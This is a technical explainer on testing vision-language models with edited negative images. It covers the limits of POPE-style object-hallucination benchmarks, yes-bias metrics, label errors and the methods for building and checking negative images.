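# Testing vision-language models with generated negative images, compared with object-hallucination benchmarks

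## What does it mean to test a model with a negative image?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and answers in text. Testing a VLM with a negative image means asking it a yes-or-no question about an image for which the correct answer is no. The negative image is usually an altered copy of a positive image, for which the correct answer is yes. The question is worded identically for both, so a model that uses the image has to change its answer.

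Suppose the question is "Is the oven door closed?" The positive image is a kitchen photograph with the door shut. The negative image is the same photograph after an image editor, a model that changes part of an existing picture, has opened the door. A model that answers yes to everything would score 100% on closed ovens and zero on open ones, so testing it only on closed ovens would not reveal the problem.

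Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, audited eight systems on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One of them, the medical VLM LLaVA-Med-7B, gave 2,513 answers, all of them yes. Always answering yes scores 48.0% on the full set of 2,548 questions, but 100% on one block of 452 questions where the finding asked about was always present. A language model that received only the question, with no X-ray, scored 91.8% on that block, higher than any of the VLMs that used the image.

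### How a VLM arrives at yes or no

Most current VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder typically cuts the picture into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that the encoder then refines these lists against one another, so that each also carries some information about the rest of the picture. The connector translates the result into the format the language model uses for words. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the connector in the Qwen3-VL models as a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token. A token is the unit a language model processes; in text, it is a word or a piece of one. The language model receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the question as a single sequence.

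From there on it works as it would with text alone, and gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the notation of *Vision Inference Former* (2026), slightly simplified:

p(next token | image, question) = softmax(W h)

Here h is the list of numbers the model computes at the current position, W converts it into one raw score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Yes" and "no" are two entries among many thousands, and the model has no separate component for choosing between them. The answer can therefore shift toward "yes" because of the picture or because of anything else that makes "yes" a likely next word.

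In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) measure that push as a margin, log p(yes) − log p(no), at the first word of the answer. Softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels, so the margin equals the raw score of "yes" minus the raw score of "no". The model answers yes when the margin is above zero. A habit of answering yes raises the margin whatever the picture shows, so the evidence in the picture has to outweigh that habit before the model answers no. Suppose the margin is 3 for the closed oven and 1 for the open one (the numbers are invented). The open oven lowers the margin, as it should, but the model still answers yes. Lan and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. When they blacked out the object in question, the margin shrank but mostly stayed positive.

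If only the words "yes" and "no" are considered, a margin of 3 corresponds to a 95% probability of yes and a margin of 1 to 73%. A user who accepts a yes only above 80% would therefore classify both ovens correctly. *VLAW* (2026), a method for training robots, uses the same cut-off when a VLM judges whether an attempt succeeded, because plain yes-or-no answers had proved too optimistic. The stricter rule doesn't change the model's perception, and it can introduce new errors. For example, a closed door in a dim kitchen, with a probability of 75%, would now count as open.

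"Yes" and "yes" are separate entries in a model's vocabulary, so *Melange* (2026) checks whether the probability of the more likely one exceeds a threshold, then does the same for "No" and "no". A model that writes its reasoning before it answers doesn't give its answer in the first token, so testers have to take it from the finished text.

### Presence and state

The question "Is there an oven?" is about the presence of an object, while "Is the oven door closed?" is about state, meaning the condition an object or scene is in. Both oven pictures contain an oven and a door, so a model could recognise every object in them and still get the state wrong.

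Early research on VLM errors focused largely on whether models correctly report which objects are present. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced POPE, a test that measures object hallucination, which means reporting an object that is not in the image. They deliberately left the number, attributes and positions of objects for later work.

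Presence and state are not always clearly distinct. A missing bolt is an absent object, but it also makes a machine unfinished. A table, by contrast, is cleared when the plates are gone, so an editor makes the negative image for "Is the table cleared?" by adding a plate rather than removing an object.

Questions about an object's state also need a cut-off, because without one a tester cannot say whether a given picture is negative. If a door is ajar, for example, neither answer is clearly correct. *VLAW* sets cut-offs of this kind for robot tasks. Opening a book counts as a success only if the cover is open beyond a set angle and stays open to the end, and wiping a whiteboard counts only if no clearly detectable marks remain.

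### Two ways to obtain a no

A tester can create a case whose correct answer is no by changing either the question or the picture. POPE takes an ordinary photograph and asks a negative question, one about something the photograph does not contain. Keeping the question and changing the picture gives a negative image. Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, call these the text axis and the vision axis of testing.

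Negative questions are easy to write and use only real photographs. They expose a model that always answers yes, but they can miss one that answers based on what is usual. For example, a model might answer as if any oven door is closed, because most are in kitchen photographs. Shown the closed oven, it would correctly answer yes to "Is the oven door closed?" and no to "Is the oven door open?" without using the picture. The copy with the door open exposes this model, because it would still answer yes to "Is the oven door closed?", which is now wrong.

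A negative question can also ask about an object that would be expected in the scene but is absent, such as a microwave in a kitchen without one. POPE includes questions of this type. But the tester can only use them when the available photographs happen to lack an expected object. Changing the question also changes the wording along with the correct answer, so a difference between two answers may come from the wording alone.

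A negative image changes the correct answer while the question stays the same. A model that ignores the picture will give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong. Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace the object that a POPE question asked about with an unrelated one, then put the same question to six models. The models answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases, although the correct answer was always no. The same six had scored between 94% and 98% on the ordinary POPE questions. They did make some use of the pictures, since the accuracy of five of them fell to 50%, the level of guessing, when the image was removed.

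Negative images have weaknesses of their own. An edit can leave traces of the object it removes. Moon and colleagues give the example of a cat's tail that remains after the cat is gone, which strongly hints that a cat was there. Because the wording stays fixed, the test also doesn't measure how the model handles a rephrased or negated question. And a test with only negative images rewards a model for habitually answering no. In the X-ray audit, another model, Mistral-Small-4-119B, answered yes to only 8.4% of the questions about whether a finding was present. A set of only negative cases would have inflated its score as much as a set of positive cases inflated LLaVA-Med-7B's.

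Even when a model changes its answer, it may not be responding to what the question asks about. Lotfinia and colleagues used unedited negative images, replacing each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. Mistral-Small-4-119B then changed 15.0% of its previously correct answers. It changed almost as many, 13.6%, when the new X-ray came from a patient for whom the correct answer was the same, so it was responding to the change of image but hardly to what the question asked about.

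### The two-by-two table

Each answer in such a test falls into one of four categories, depending on the correct answer and the model's answer. Suppose a model sees ten images of closed ovens and ten of open ones, each with the question "Is the oven door closed?"

| | Door closed (correct answer: yes) | Door open (correct answer: no) |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 9 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) |
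| Model answers no | 1 (false negative) | 6 (true negatives) |

All the basic rates come from these four counts. The last column gives the same rates for a model that answers yes to all twenty.

| Measure | How to compute it | This model | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all answers | 15/20 = 75% | 50% |
| Hit rate, or recall | yeses to closed doors ÷ closed doors | 9/10 = 90% | 100% |
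| False-yes rate | yeses to open doors ÷ open doors | 4/10 = 40% | 100% |
| Precision | yeses to closed doors ÷ all yeses | 9/13 = 69% | 50% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 78% | 67% |
| Yes rate | all yeses ÷ all answers | 13/20 = 65% | 100% |

F1, which combines precision and recall in one number, favors models that tend to answer yes. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, a model that always said yes would have an F1 of 67%, while one that guessed by coin toss would have an F1 of 50%, though both would have 50% accuracy. In one setting of the early POPE results, MultiModal-GPT, a model from 2023, answered yes to every question and had an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.67%. Li and colleagues used F1 as their main measure for POPE, but they also reported the yes rate, which reveals this tendency.

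Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of cases. If the model in the table were tested on 90 closed ovens and 10 open ones and erred at the same rates as before, its accuracy would rise to 87% and its precision to 95%, though it would still accept four of the ten open doors. A model that always answered yes would be more accurate, at 90%. The hit rate and the false-yes rate do not depend on the mix, because each uses only one column of the two-by-two table. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of negative cases answered correctly, does not depend on it either, and any constant answer gets 50%. On the X-ray questions about the presence of a finding, LLaVA-Med-7B had an accuracy of 59.7% and a balanced accuracy of 50.0%.

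A model's yes rate needs to be compared with the share of cases in which yes is correct. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, use the gap between the two as their most direct measure of the tendency to say yes too often. However, a small gap does not prove good judgement, because wrong yeses and wrong noes offset each other in the total. *VLAW* reports counts for 40 robot attempts, of which 22 succeeded. Asked directly, the VLM answered yes 23 times, but only 15 of those answers were correct. The other eight were for failed attempts, a false-yes rate of 44% (8 of 18), and the VLM also wrongly answered no for seven successful attempts.

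### Who relies on the answer

According to *FailBench* (2026), a VLM's verdict on whether a robot's attempt succeeded can serve as a training reward, filter training data, rank control programs or trigger another try. Software agents, which operate a computer for a user, need a similar check because a run can look finished while the edits are still unsaved. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a VLM judge accepted such failed runs and found false-yes rates of 15.4%, 27.9% and 24.8% in three test environments. In factory inspection, *FORGE* (2026) shows a model a screw and asks "Is it normal?" For an assembly, the check may be whether all required parts are present and in an allowed position, as *ADClaw* (2026) describes.

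In all of these uses, yes means "done" or "in order", and nobody looks again after a yes. A wrong no usually leads to a second look or a repeated attempt, while a wrong yes leaves a fault, such as the missing bolt, uncorrected. *CANDID* (2026), a system for desktop agents, instructs its checker, "Prefer false negatives over false positives." Which error is more dangerous depends on how the question is worded. When the question is whether an X-ray shows a disease, the dangerous error is a false no, and a false yes is a false alarm.

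A false acceptance does more damage when other work builds on it. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of robot programming by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), describes how the damage varies. During a run, a false acceptance ends a single attempt too early. In a library of robot skills, it gets stored and reused, and as a training reward it can teach the robot to repeat the failure. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports learning experiments in which rewards for things the agent had not done were more harmful than missing rewards. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say that wrong verdicts on software agents corrupt both benchmarks and training data. Two older judges had false-yes rates of at least 45% and 22%, while their own judge, which gathers screenshot evidence separately for each requirement of the task, brought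 the rate close to zero.

A checker that answers no too readily is also unsafe. In one study that the robotics survey describes, a monitor watched a robot and reset it whenever it judged the attempt was failing. Even a monitor that caught every failure immediately would have done more harm than good if its false-alarm rate exceeded about 2% to 3%. A real monitor, with a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, did worse than never intervening.

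## How does POPE test for objects that are not there, and what does it miss?

POPE was a response to problems with an older measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which dates from 2018. To use CHAIR, a tester has a model describe a photograph, picks out the objects that the caption mentions, and checks them against a list of what the photograph contains. Two rates follow:

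CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

Suppose two captions mention three objects each, and one of the six, a kettle, is not in the picture. CHAIR_I is then 1/6, or 17%, and CHAIR_S is 1/2, or 50%.

Both rates depend heavily on how the tester words the request. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA, an open VLM from 2023, to "Generate a short caption of the image", 32.7% of its captions contained a hallucinated object. When they asked it to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the figure was 62.7%. The second request also made the captions about 40% longer, and a longer caption has more chances to include an error. Another model, mPLUG-Owl, wrote captions nearly three times as long under the second request, and its CHAIR_S rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. InstructBLIP kept its captions very short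 under both prompts and stayed below 4%. CHAIR has no penalty for leaving things out, so a model that writes short captions looks reliable. The rewording also changed how some models ranked. The tester also needs hand-written rules to recognise which words in a caption name an object.

### How POPE builds its questions

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) replaces the caption with short yes-or-no questions. Li and colleagues took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which annotators were meant to mark every object in 80 categories, so an unmarked category should be absent from the picture. For each photograph, the researchers wrote six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about marked objects and three about absent ones, so half of the correct answers are yes.

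They chose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three versions of the test:

- Random: any absent category can come up.
- Popular: the questions use the categories that are most frequent in the whole collection but absent from this photograph.
- Adversarial: the questions use the absent categories that most often appear together with the objects in this photograph.

For a picture of a laid table with no chairs, the question might be about a giraffe in the random version, a car in the popular version and a chair in the adversarial version. Each version has 3,000 questions. All three use the same photographs and the same 1,500 questions whose answer is yes, so any difference in a model's score between versions comes from the choice of absent objects.

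The popular and adversarial versions follow from an analysis of what models hallucinate. Li and colleagues took the captions of four models and worked out, for each image, what share of the hallucinated objects belonged to the k most frequent categories in MSCOCO. They then averaged over the n images:

HR@k = (1/n) × Σ (hallucinated objects among the top k ÷ all hallucinated objects)

The ten most frequent categories accounted for 42% to 55% of hallucinated objects, depending on the model. If the models had hallucinated all 80 categories equally often, the share would have been 12.5%. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of hallucinated objects belonged to the ten categories that most often accompany dining tables. Li and colleagues attribute these patterns to the instruction data used in training, much of which was built from MSCOCO. The counts fit that explanation but cannot confirm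 it, because chairs and cups are also common around tables in any other data the models might have learned from.

### The first results

The 2023 scores are out of date, but they still show what POPE can detect. The false-yes rates in this table are calculated from the published accuracy and hit rate.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-yes rate | F1 | Yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
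| mPLUG-Owl | random | 53.30% | 99.53% | 92.9% | 68.06% | 96.23% |
| mPLUG-Owl | adversarial | 50.67% | 99.33% | 98.0% | 66.82% | 98.67% |
| MiniGPT-4 | random | 77.83% | 82.67% | 27.0% | 78.86% | 54.83% |
| MiniGPT-4 | adversarial | 66.60% | 83.27% | 50.1% | 71.37% | 66.67% |
| InstructBLIP | random | 88.73% | 93.93% | 16.5% | 89.29% | 55.20% |
| InstructBLIP | adversarial | 74.37% | 93.33% | 44.6% | 78.45% | 68.97% |

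mPLUG-Owl found nearly every object that was there and also nearly every object that was not. InstructBLIP was the best of the five models in the comparison, and in the random version it accepted about one absent object in six. When the absent object was one that usually goes with the scene, it accepted almost half.

An F1 of 68% sounds better than an accuracy of 53%, yet both describe the same answers from mPLUG-Owl. As in the oven example, always saying yes to a balanced set of questions gives an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 67%. Another way to write F1 makes the reason visible:

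F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. On POPE, a model that always says yes gets 1,500 true positives and 1,500 false positives, so its F1 is 3,000 ÷ 4,500 = 0.667. mPLUG-Owl's F1 was only 1.4 points higher than this score, which requires no picture. Correct noes do not appear in the formula. A model that always says no also has an accuracy of 50%, but its F1 is zero.

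LLaVA's results are weak evidence that POPE is stable across prompt wordings, which was one of the original arguments for the benchmark. Li and colleagues tested LLaVA with four wordings of the POPE question and found that F1 varied far less than CHAIR_I did across four caption prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.78 against 3.22. But the four F1 scores lay between 66.67% and 68.65%, about what a model would get by always answering yes, and a model that answers yes to almost everything will score about the same under any wording.

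The comparison with captions is better evidence. It used InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, whose answers were more balanced. InstructBLIP had answered no for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 had answered no for 1,445 objects, and 5 of them appeared in its captions. A no in POPE therefore agrees with what the model writes when it describes the picture freely, though both the answer and the description can be wrong.

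### Errors in the answer key

POPE takes its correct answers from the MSCOCO annotations, which are less complete than its design requires. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-label all 500 photographs by consensus. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. Some of the wrong "yes" answers came from lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" answers mostly involved objects that are hard to spot, such as people behind glass or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. Ambiguous cases included questions about a bear when the photograph showed a teddy bear.

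The errors favour models that tend to answer yes. With 9.3% of 1,500 labels wrong, models are scored as correct on about 140 questions when they report an object that is not there. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. The table gives the scores for five of them, averaged over the three versions.

| Model | Yes rate on POPE | POPE rank (F1) | RePOPE rank (F1) |
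|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1 (90.1%) | 10 (91.3%) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 4 (89.7%) | 12 (91.1%) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 3 (89.9%) | 1 (94.2%) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12 (88.7%) | 2 (94.1%) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 14 (87.4%) | 4 (92.9%) |

The three models that said yes less often moved up, and the other two moved down. Even before the correction, the F1 order was a questionable ranking of hallucination. InternVL2.5-26B came first with an average of 217 false yeses per version, while Ovis2-8B averaged 76 and came second by 0.1 points.

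In the random version, the number of false yeses almost doubled for most models after the correction. InternVL2.5-26B went from 60 to 111 and Ovis2-4B from 24 to 49. Wrong labels had hidden about half of the hallucinations this version could have caught. Neuhaus and Hein conclude that this version's original negative questions are saturated, meaning models make too few errors on them to be compared reliably. The new labels help only a little, since many models still get more than 90% of both the yes and the no questions right.

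### Harder questions about the same kind of picture

Several later benchmarks leave the photographs unaltered and make the questions harder. *H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) adds questions about colour, material and shape. In the random version, InstructBLIP answered 85.8% of the object questions correctly but only 72.2% of the attribute questions. Its attribute score fell to 64.1% when the false attribute belonged to something else in the picture, such as when the model was asked whether a road sign was green but the green object was a tree.

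The bias toward answering yes did not extend to attribute questions. mPLUG-Owl answered yes to 93% of the object questions in the random version and 45% of the attribute questions. A model's yes rate on POPE is therefore a poor guide to how it will answer a question about state.

In POPE, "no" is always an obvious option. Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, instead wrote questions that assume the object is present, such as "Where is the spoon in the picture?" If there is no spoon, the correct answer is "nowhere". Only about 0.4% of the questions in existing datasets had such an answer, so they generated 29,500 more with ChatGPT. ChatGPT first listed objects that a photograph's caption did not mention, then rephrased a template question about one of them. Human annotators found about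 92% of a sample valid. When ChatGPT wrote questions in one step, only about half of those that had passed an automatic check were valid.

None of the ten models tested, all from 2023 or earlier, gave exactly the expected word on more than 5.1% of the generated questions. Under a looser rule that accepts any of eight negative answers, such as "none" or "nobody", the best model reached 17.9%. These numbers overstate the problem because both rules count "There is no spoon in the picture" as wrong, as Lovenia and colleagues point out. The relative scores are more informative. Models trained specifically to answer questions about images did worse when the missing object was closely related to the scene, which matches the difference between POPE's random and adversarial versions.

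### When the scene points the wrong way

In most POPE questions, the correct answer is what one would expect from the scene. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, looked for questions where it is not. For the yes questions, they gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects in a photograph and had it predict whether each smaller object would be there too. They kept the objects that were present although GPT-5 had predicted no. For the no questions, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. They found the most similar other photograph in the collection and selected the objects absent from the original photograph whose names best fitted the similar one. The set has 1,000 yes and 1,000 no questions on MSCOCO pictures. They checked a sample of 300 by hand and found errors in about 2%.

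A small pilot changed only the object named in 50 POPE questions, keeping the image and the correct answer the same. In one example, the image showed a baseball field, and "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" became a question about a vehicle that was also there. The F1 scores of three open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from between 96% and 98% to about 58%.

On the full benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.55% and GPT-5 scored 78.61%. These are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for yes and the F1 for no, so a model gains no advantage by always saying yes. A model that always gives the same answer scores 33.3%, as Llama-3.2-11B-Vision did by answering no every time.

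The better models no longer erred mainly by saying yes to absent objects. GPT-5 accepted 11% of the absent objects but missed 29% of the present ones, and Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 15% and missed 25%. In both kinds of error, the answer follows what the scene suggests, whereas a habit of saying yes would explain only the accepted absent objects.

The objects in the yes half are smaller than the median object in their picture, which makes them harder to see. Size does not fully explain the lower hit rate, however, because Qwen3-VL-8B's hit rate was also lower for large objects, at 85% compared with 96% on POPE. GPT-5 helped to pick the questions, and the yes half consists of objects it did not predict, so its own score on that half may be lower than it would be on questions chosen by another model.

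### One false detail among true ones

*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses longer questions. If a picture shows a cat and a door frame, the correct answer to "Can you see cat and door frame?" is yes. A second version replaces the door frame with a pillar, so the correct answer is no. Other questions change an attribute or a relation between objects instead.

In a first experiment, every question contained one false detail, so the correct answer was always no. With a single object in the question, InternVL3.5-14B was right about 80% of the time on one set of photographs and 58% on another. As questions included more true details alongside the false one, accuracy fell to about 20% and 15%. Without questions whose correct answer was yes, the experiment cannot show whether the model missed the false detail or became more likely to agree as descriptions got longer.

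The main benchmark deals with this by pairing. Each false question has a true counterpart about the same image, both have five answer options, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly:

paired accuracy = (1/N) × Σ (true question correct × false question correct)

Here each factor is 1 or 0, and guessing gives 1/5 × 1/5 = 4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model overall in the comparison, scored 58% to 78% on the first set of photographs and 50% to 65% on the second, depending on the type of question. It did worst when asked a "what" question about an object with a wrong attribute, where it has to reject the question rather than answer it.

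The formula resembles the pair score for negative images, but each pair is two questions about one picture. A language model wrote the false details, a VLM filtered them, and people checked only samples, so some of the errors may come from the benchmark itself.

### Good scores with most of the picture gone

All of these tests depend on the assumption that a model needs to see the object to answer correctly. Lan and colleagues, whose object-replacement experiment was described earlier, tested that assumption on ordinary POPE questions by removing part of the model's input.

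They first deleted visual tokens at random between the encoder and the language model. With 75% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of their tokens deleted than with none deleted. Alone, this is weak evidence that the models don't use the image, because the encoder has already mixed information from different parts of the picture, and the remaining tokens may still describe the parts whose tokens were deleted.

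Lan and colleagues therefore also damaged the pictures themselves, before the encoder.

| Condition | POPE accuracy of seven models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 94% to 98% |
| Half of the area black | 85% to 89% |
| Three quarters of the area black | 76% to 81% |
| 75% random noise mixed in | 54% to 75% |
| No picture | 50% to 57% |

They call the losses disproportionately small for such severe damage. That is fair for the blackened pictures if accuracy is taken to measure how well a model sees detail, since a quarter of a photograph is often enough to recognise a kitchen or a street. The losses look larger if one counts errors, because Qwen3-VL-32B made almost five times as many mistakes when its accuracy fell from 96% to 81%. The models do use the image, but they can get a large part of the score from a rough impression of the scene.

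Most of the models also rarely answered "unknown" when it was offered as a third option. Four of the seven chose it for at most 3% of the pictures with heavy noise. The other three chose it for 16%, 78% and 81% of them, but almost never when there was no picture.

### Does POPE still separate current models?

*SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, November 2026) reported POPE accuracies for several small open systems. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 92.1% on the random version, 89.1% on the popular one and 87.6% on the adversarial one. The best system in the comparison combined this model with a larger one and zoomed in on parts of the picture. It scored 93.1%, 90.6% and 89.0%, a gain of 1.0 to 1.5 points.

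The RePOPE labels explain why scores can rise only a little above this. Averaged over the three versions, a viewer who makes no mistakes would lose 5.5 points to wrong labels (half of 9.3 plus half of 1.7) and so score at most 94.5%. If the viewer were also marked wrong on every ambiguous question, the score would be about 85%. Qwen3-VL-2B's results already lie within that range. Ding and Zhang found the same problem in their system's errors. In most cases where it accepted a wrong answer early, RePOPE had corrected or removed the label. Lan and colleagues report scores of 94% to 98%, which are partly above the range. A model can score above it by agreeing with wrong labels, and a different selection of questions may also have contributed.

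Figures from Xiao and colleagues show that a POPE score now predicts little. DASH, in this table, has the same yes-or-no format as POPE, but it uses difficult photographs found by searching a huge collection of web images. The last column gives paired accuracy for questions about several attributes.

| Model | POPE | DASH | FINER, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 88.2% | 58.0% | 13.0% |
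| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 88.6% | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 89.5% | 55.8% | 68.1% |

Among competent models, differences of a point or two on POPE mean very little. LLaVA-1.6-7B, the oldest of the four, beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B on POPE but scores far below it on the other two benchmarks. InternVL3.5-14B is first on POPE and last on DASH. POPE can still reveal a system that does unusually badly. In Ding and Zhang's tests, DeepEyes-7B scored 81.8% on the adversarial version when it could zoom in with a tool, and 87.3% without the tool.

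### What an unaltered photograph leaves open

Better labels and harder questions would not remove a more basic limit. To know whether a model responds to an object, one would want to compare its answers in the same scene with and without that object:

P(yes | this scene, object present) − P(yes | this scene, object absent)

An ordinary photograph either contains the object or doesn't, so it can be used to estimate the hit rate or the false-yes rate, but not both. POPE estimates the two rates from different pictures, so the gap between them also reflects every other difference between those pictures. Suppose a model says there is a chair whenever it recognises a dining room or an office. It will find most chairs, and it will correctly deny chairs on beaches and motorways. POPE's adversarial version reveals this habit only if the collection happens to include dining rooms without chairs. ORIC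 deliberately looks for such cases, but the rooms without chairs are still different rooms from the ones with chairs.

POPE's weakness is therefore that a model can correctly answer yes about a chair because of the table next to it. A yes about an absent chair is an error whatever the reason. Lan and colleagues measured how often the surroundings are enough for a yes. Their seven models said yes to 93% to 99% of POPE questions about objects that were present, and still said yes to 67% to 94% after the researchers blacked out exactly the object's pixels.

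Part of this is reasonable, since a black shape with the outline of a dog is good evidence of a dog. When a black rectangle covered the whole area and hid the outline too, the range was 44% to 84%. Even then, "yes" can be a sensible guess, because the object may still be behind the rectangle. To make a picture where the correct answer is definitely "no", the tester has to remove the object and fill in the background, as Moon and colleagues do in BEAF.

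## How are negative images made, and how is each one checked?

A tester can make a negative image by removing an object and filling in the background, replacing the object, describing the change to an image editor in words, generating a new picture from a prompt, copying in a region from another scan, or rendering the whole scene with a program. None of these methods is reliable enough to use without checking the result. If the statement is still true in the negative image, the test marks a correct answer wrong. If other things in the image changed too, the tester can't tell which change affected the model's answer.

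### Methods of construction

In inpainting, the tester masks part of an image and a generative model fills it in. *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026), a benchmark of small differences between paired images, used this method to change the number of fruits, people or buildings in a picture. Annotators drew a box around one object, the researchers covered it with a black rectangle, and an image editor filled the rectangle with background. The mask is meant to keep the change in one place, but traces of the object outside the mask remain, such as its shadow or its reflection in a window. A larger mask would cover the shadow, but the editor would have to fill a larger area, which can produce smeared texture.

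Replacing the object, as Lan and colleagues did with POPE photographs, avoids leaving an unexplained gap in the scene. But if a stool replaces a chair, people may disagree on whether the answer to "Is there a chair?" is now no. An unlikely replacement, such as a giraffe, may affect the model's answer by making the scene odd.

A written instruction is usually the most practical way to change an object's state, because the object has to stay in the picture but take on a new shape. The tester writes "open the oven door", and the image editor selects which pixels to change. This gives the tester less control over the rest of the picture, since the editor may shift the whole image by a few pixels or alter things the instruction didn't mention.

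A picture generated from a prompt contains no traces of an earlier version, but it also has no exact positive counterpart, because two pictures generated from almost identical prompts can differ everywhere. Generators often fail to draw what the prompt describes. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested generators on VVRBench, a set of 10,000 drawing tasks such as placing a purple circle below a yellow square. GPT-Image-2 solved 98% of the simplest fifth of the tasks but only 66% of the most complex fifth. The best open model, FLUX.2-dev, solved 19% overall.

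With medical scans, a tester can align two images so that body parts line up, then copy a region from one into the other, for example to cover a lesion with healthy tissue. Every pixel still comes from a real scan, but the border of the copied region may show a jump in brightness or a vessel that stops abruptly. Signs of the disease elsewhere in the scan also remain.

Rendering gives the most control because the program stores the position, size and color of every object, so it can remove one without changing any other pixels. However, results on rendered scenes may not hold for photographs. Kim and colleagues asked models which object had disappeared between two images. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 93% of the time on edited photographs and 78% on rendered shapes, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84% on the photographs and 94% on the shapes.

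| Method | Control | Realism | Cost | What it may leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking and filling in | High over the place, lower over the content | High for small objects | Low, plus one mask per image | Shadows, reflections, smeared texture |
| Replacing an object | Medium | Depends on how well the new object fits | Low | An object that looks out of place |
| Written instruction | Medium | High | Low | Small changes anywhere in the picture |
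| Generating from a prompt | Low | Medium to high | Low, but many rejects | No edit traces, but no exact match either |
| Swapping a region between scans | High | High if the scans align well | High, needs matched scans and experts | Seams, related signs elsewhere |
| Rendering from a program | Complete | Low for simple shapes | Low per image once the program exists | Nothing, if only the object changes |

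Some negative images need no editing. Kim and colleagues paired frames from the same video, such as one before and one after someone peels an apple. They also matched each factory photograph showing a missing or extra part to the most similar photograph of a normal product. In these pairs, the hands, camera and lighting may change along with the object's state.

### From statement to finished image

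In the oven example from the first section, the tester starts with a photograph of a closed oven and the statement "The oven door is closed," and sets the cut-off at a fully open door. Some properties have no clear cut-off. Li and colleagues found no stable point at which people start calling a shape large, so VVRBench compares an object's size only with the sizes of other objects.

A tester can also choose what to change from the model's own explanation. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) developed this method, called explanation-driven counterfactual testing, in *EDCT-Bench*. A VLM answers a question and explains its answer. An editor then alters something the explanation mentioned, and the VLM answers again. If the explanation identifies a racket by its strings, for instance, the editor replaces them with a solid surface. Such an edit doesn't always produce a negative image. A car without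 headlights is still a car, so "yes" can remain the correct answer.

The next step is to write the editing instruction. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) had a VLM write it for CW-Bench, a set of image pairs for training and testing. The VLM received a photograph with a multiple-choice question and picked a wrong option that one local edit could make true. It had to reject options that depended on tiny details or a new camera angle. In the instruction, it had to describe the object and its location, specify the change, ask for the same material and style, and list everything that should stay the same. For the oven, the instruction might be: "The oven under the stove has its door shut. Open the door fully so that it lies flat, with the same black glass and steel frame. Keep the stove, cupboards, floor, framing and lighting unchanged." Even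 for this small edit, the image editor has to generate the inside of the oven from scratch.

The editor then succeeded on 4,396 of the 5,079 edits that Sun and colleagues attempted (86.6%). The work took about 17 hours with two parallel workers and cost about 643 yuan, or 0.13 yuan per attempt, so generating images is cheap compared with having people check them.

### Is the statement now false?

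Sun and colleagues had a VLM compare each successfully edited image with its original to confirm that the correct answer had changed and the rest of the scene had not. Only 2,959 of the 4,396 pairs passed, or 58% of all attempts, including failed edits. The published checking prompt contains the edit instruction but not the test question. A checker told that the oven door is supposed to be open may be biased toward judging it open. A safer check would be to show the edited image alone and ask whether the door is open, closed or impossible to judge.

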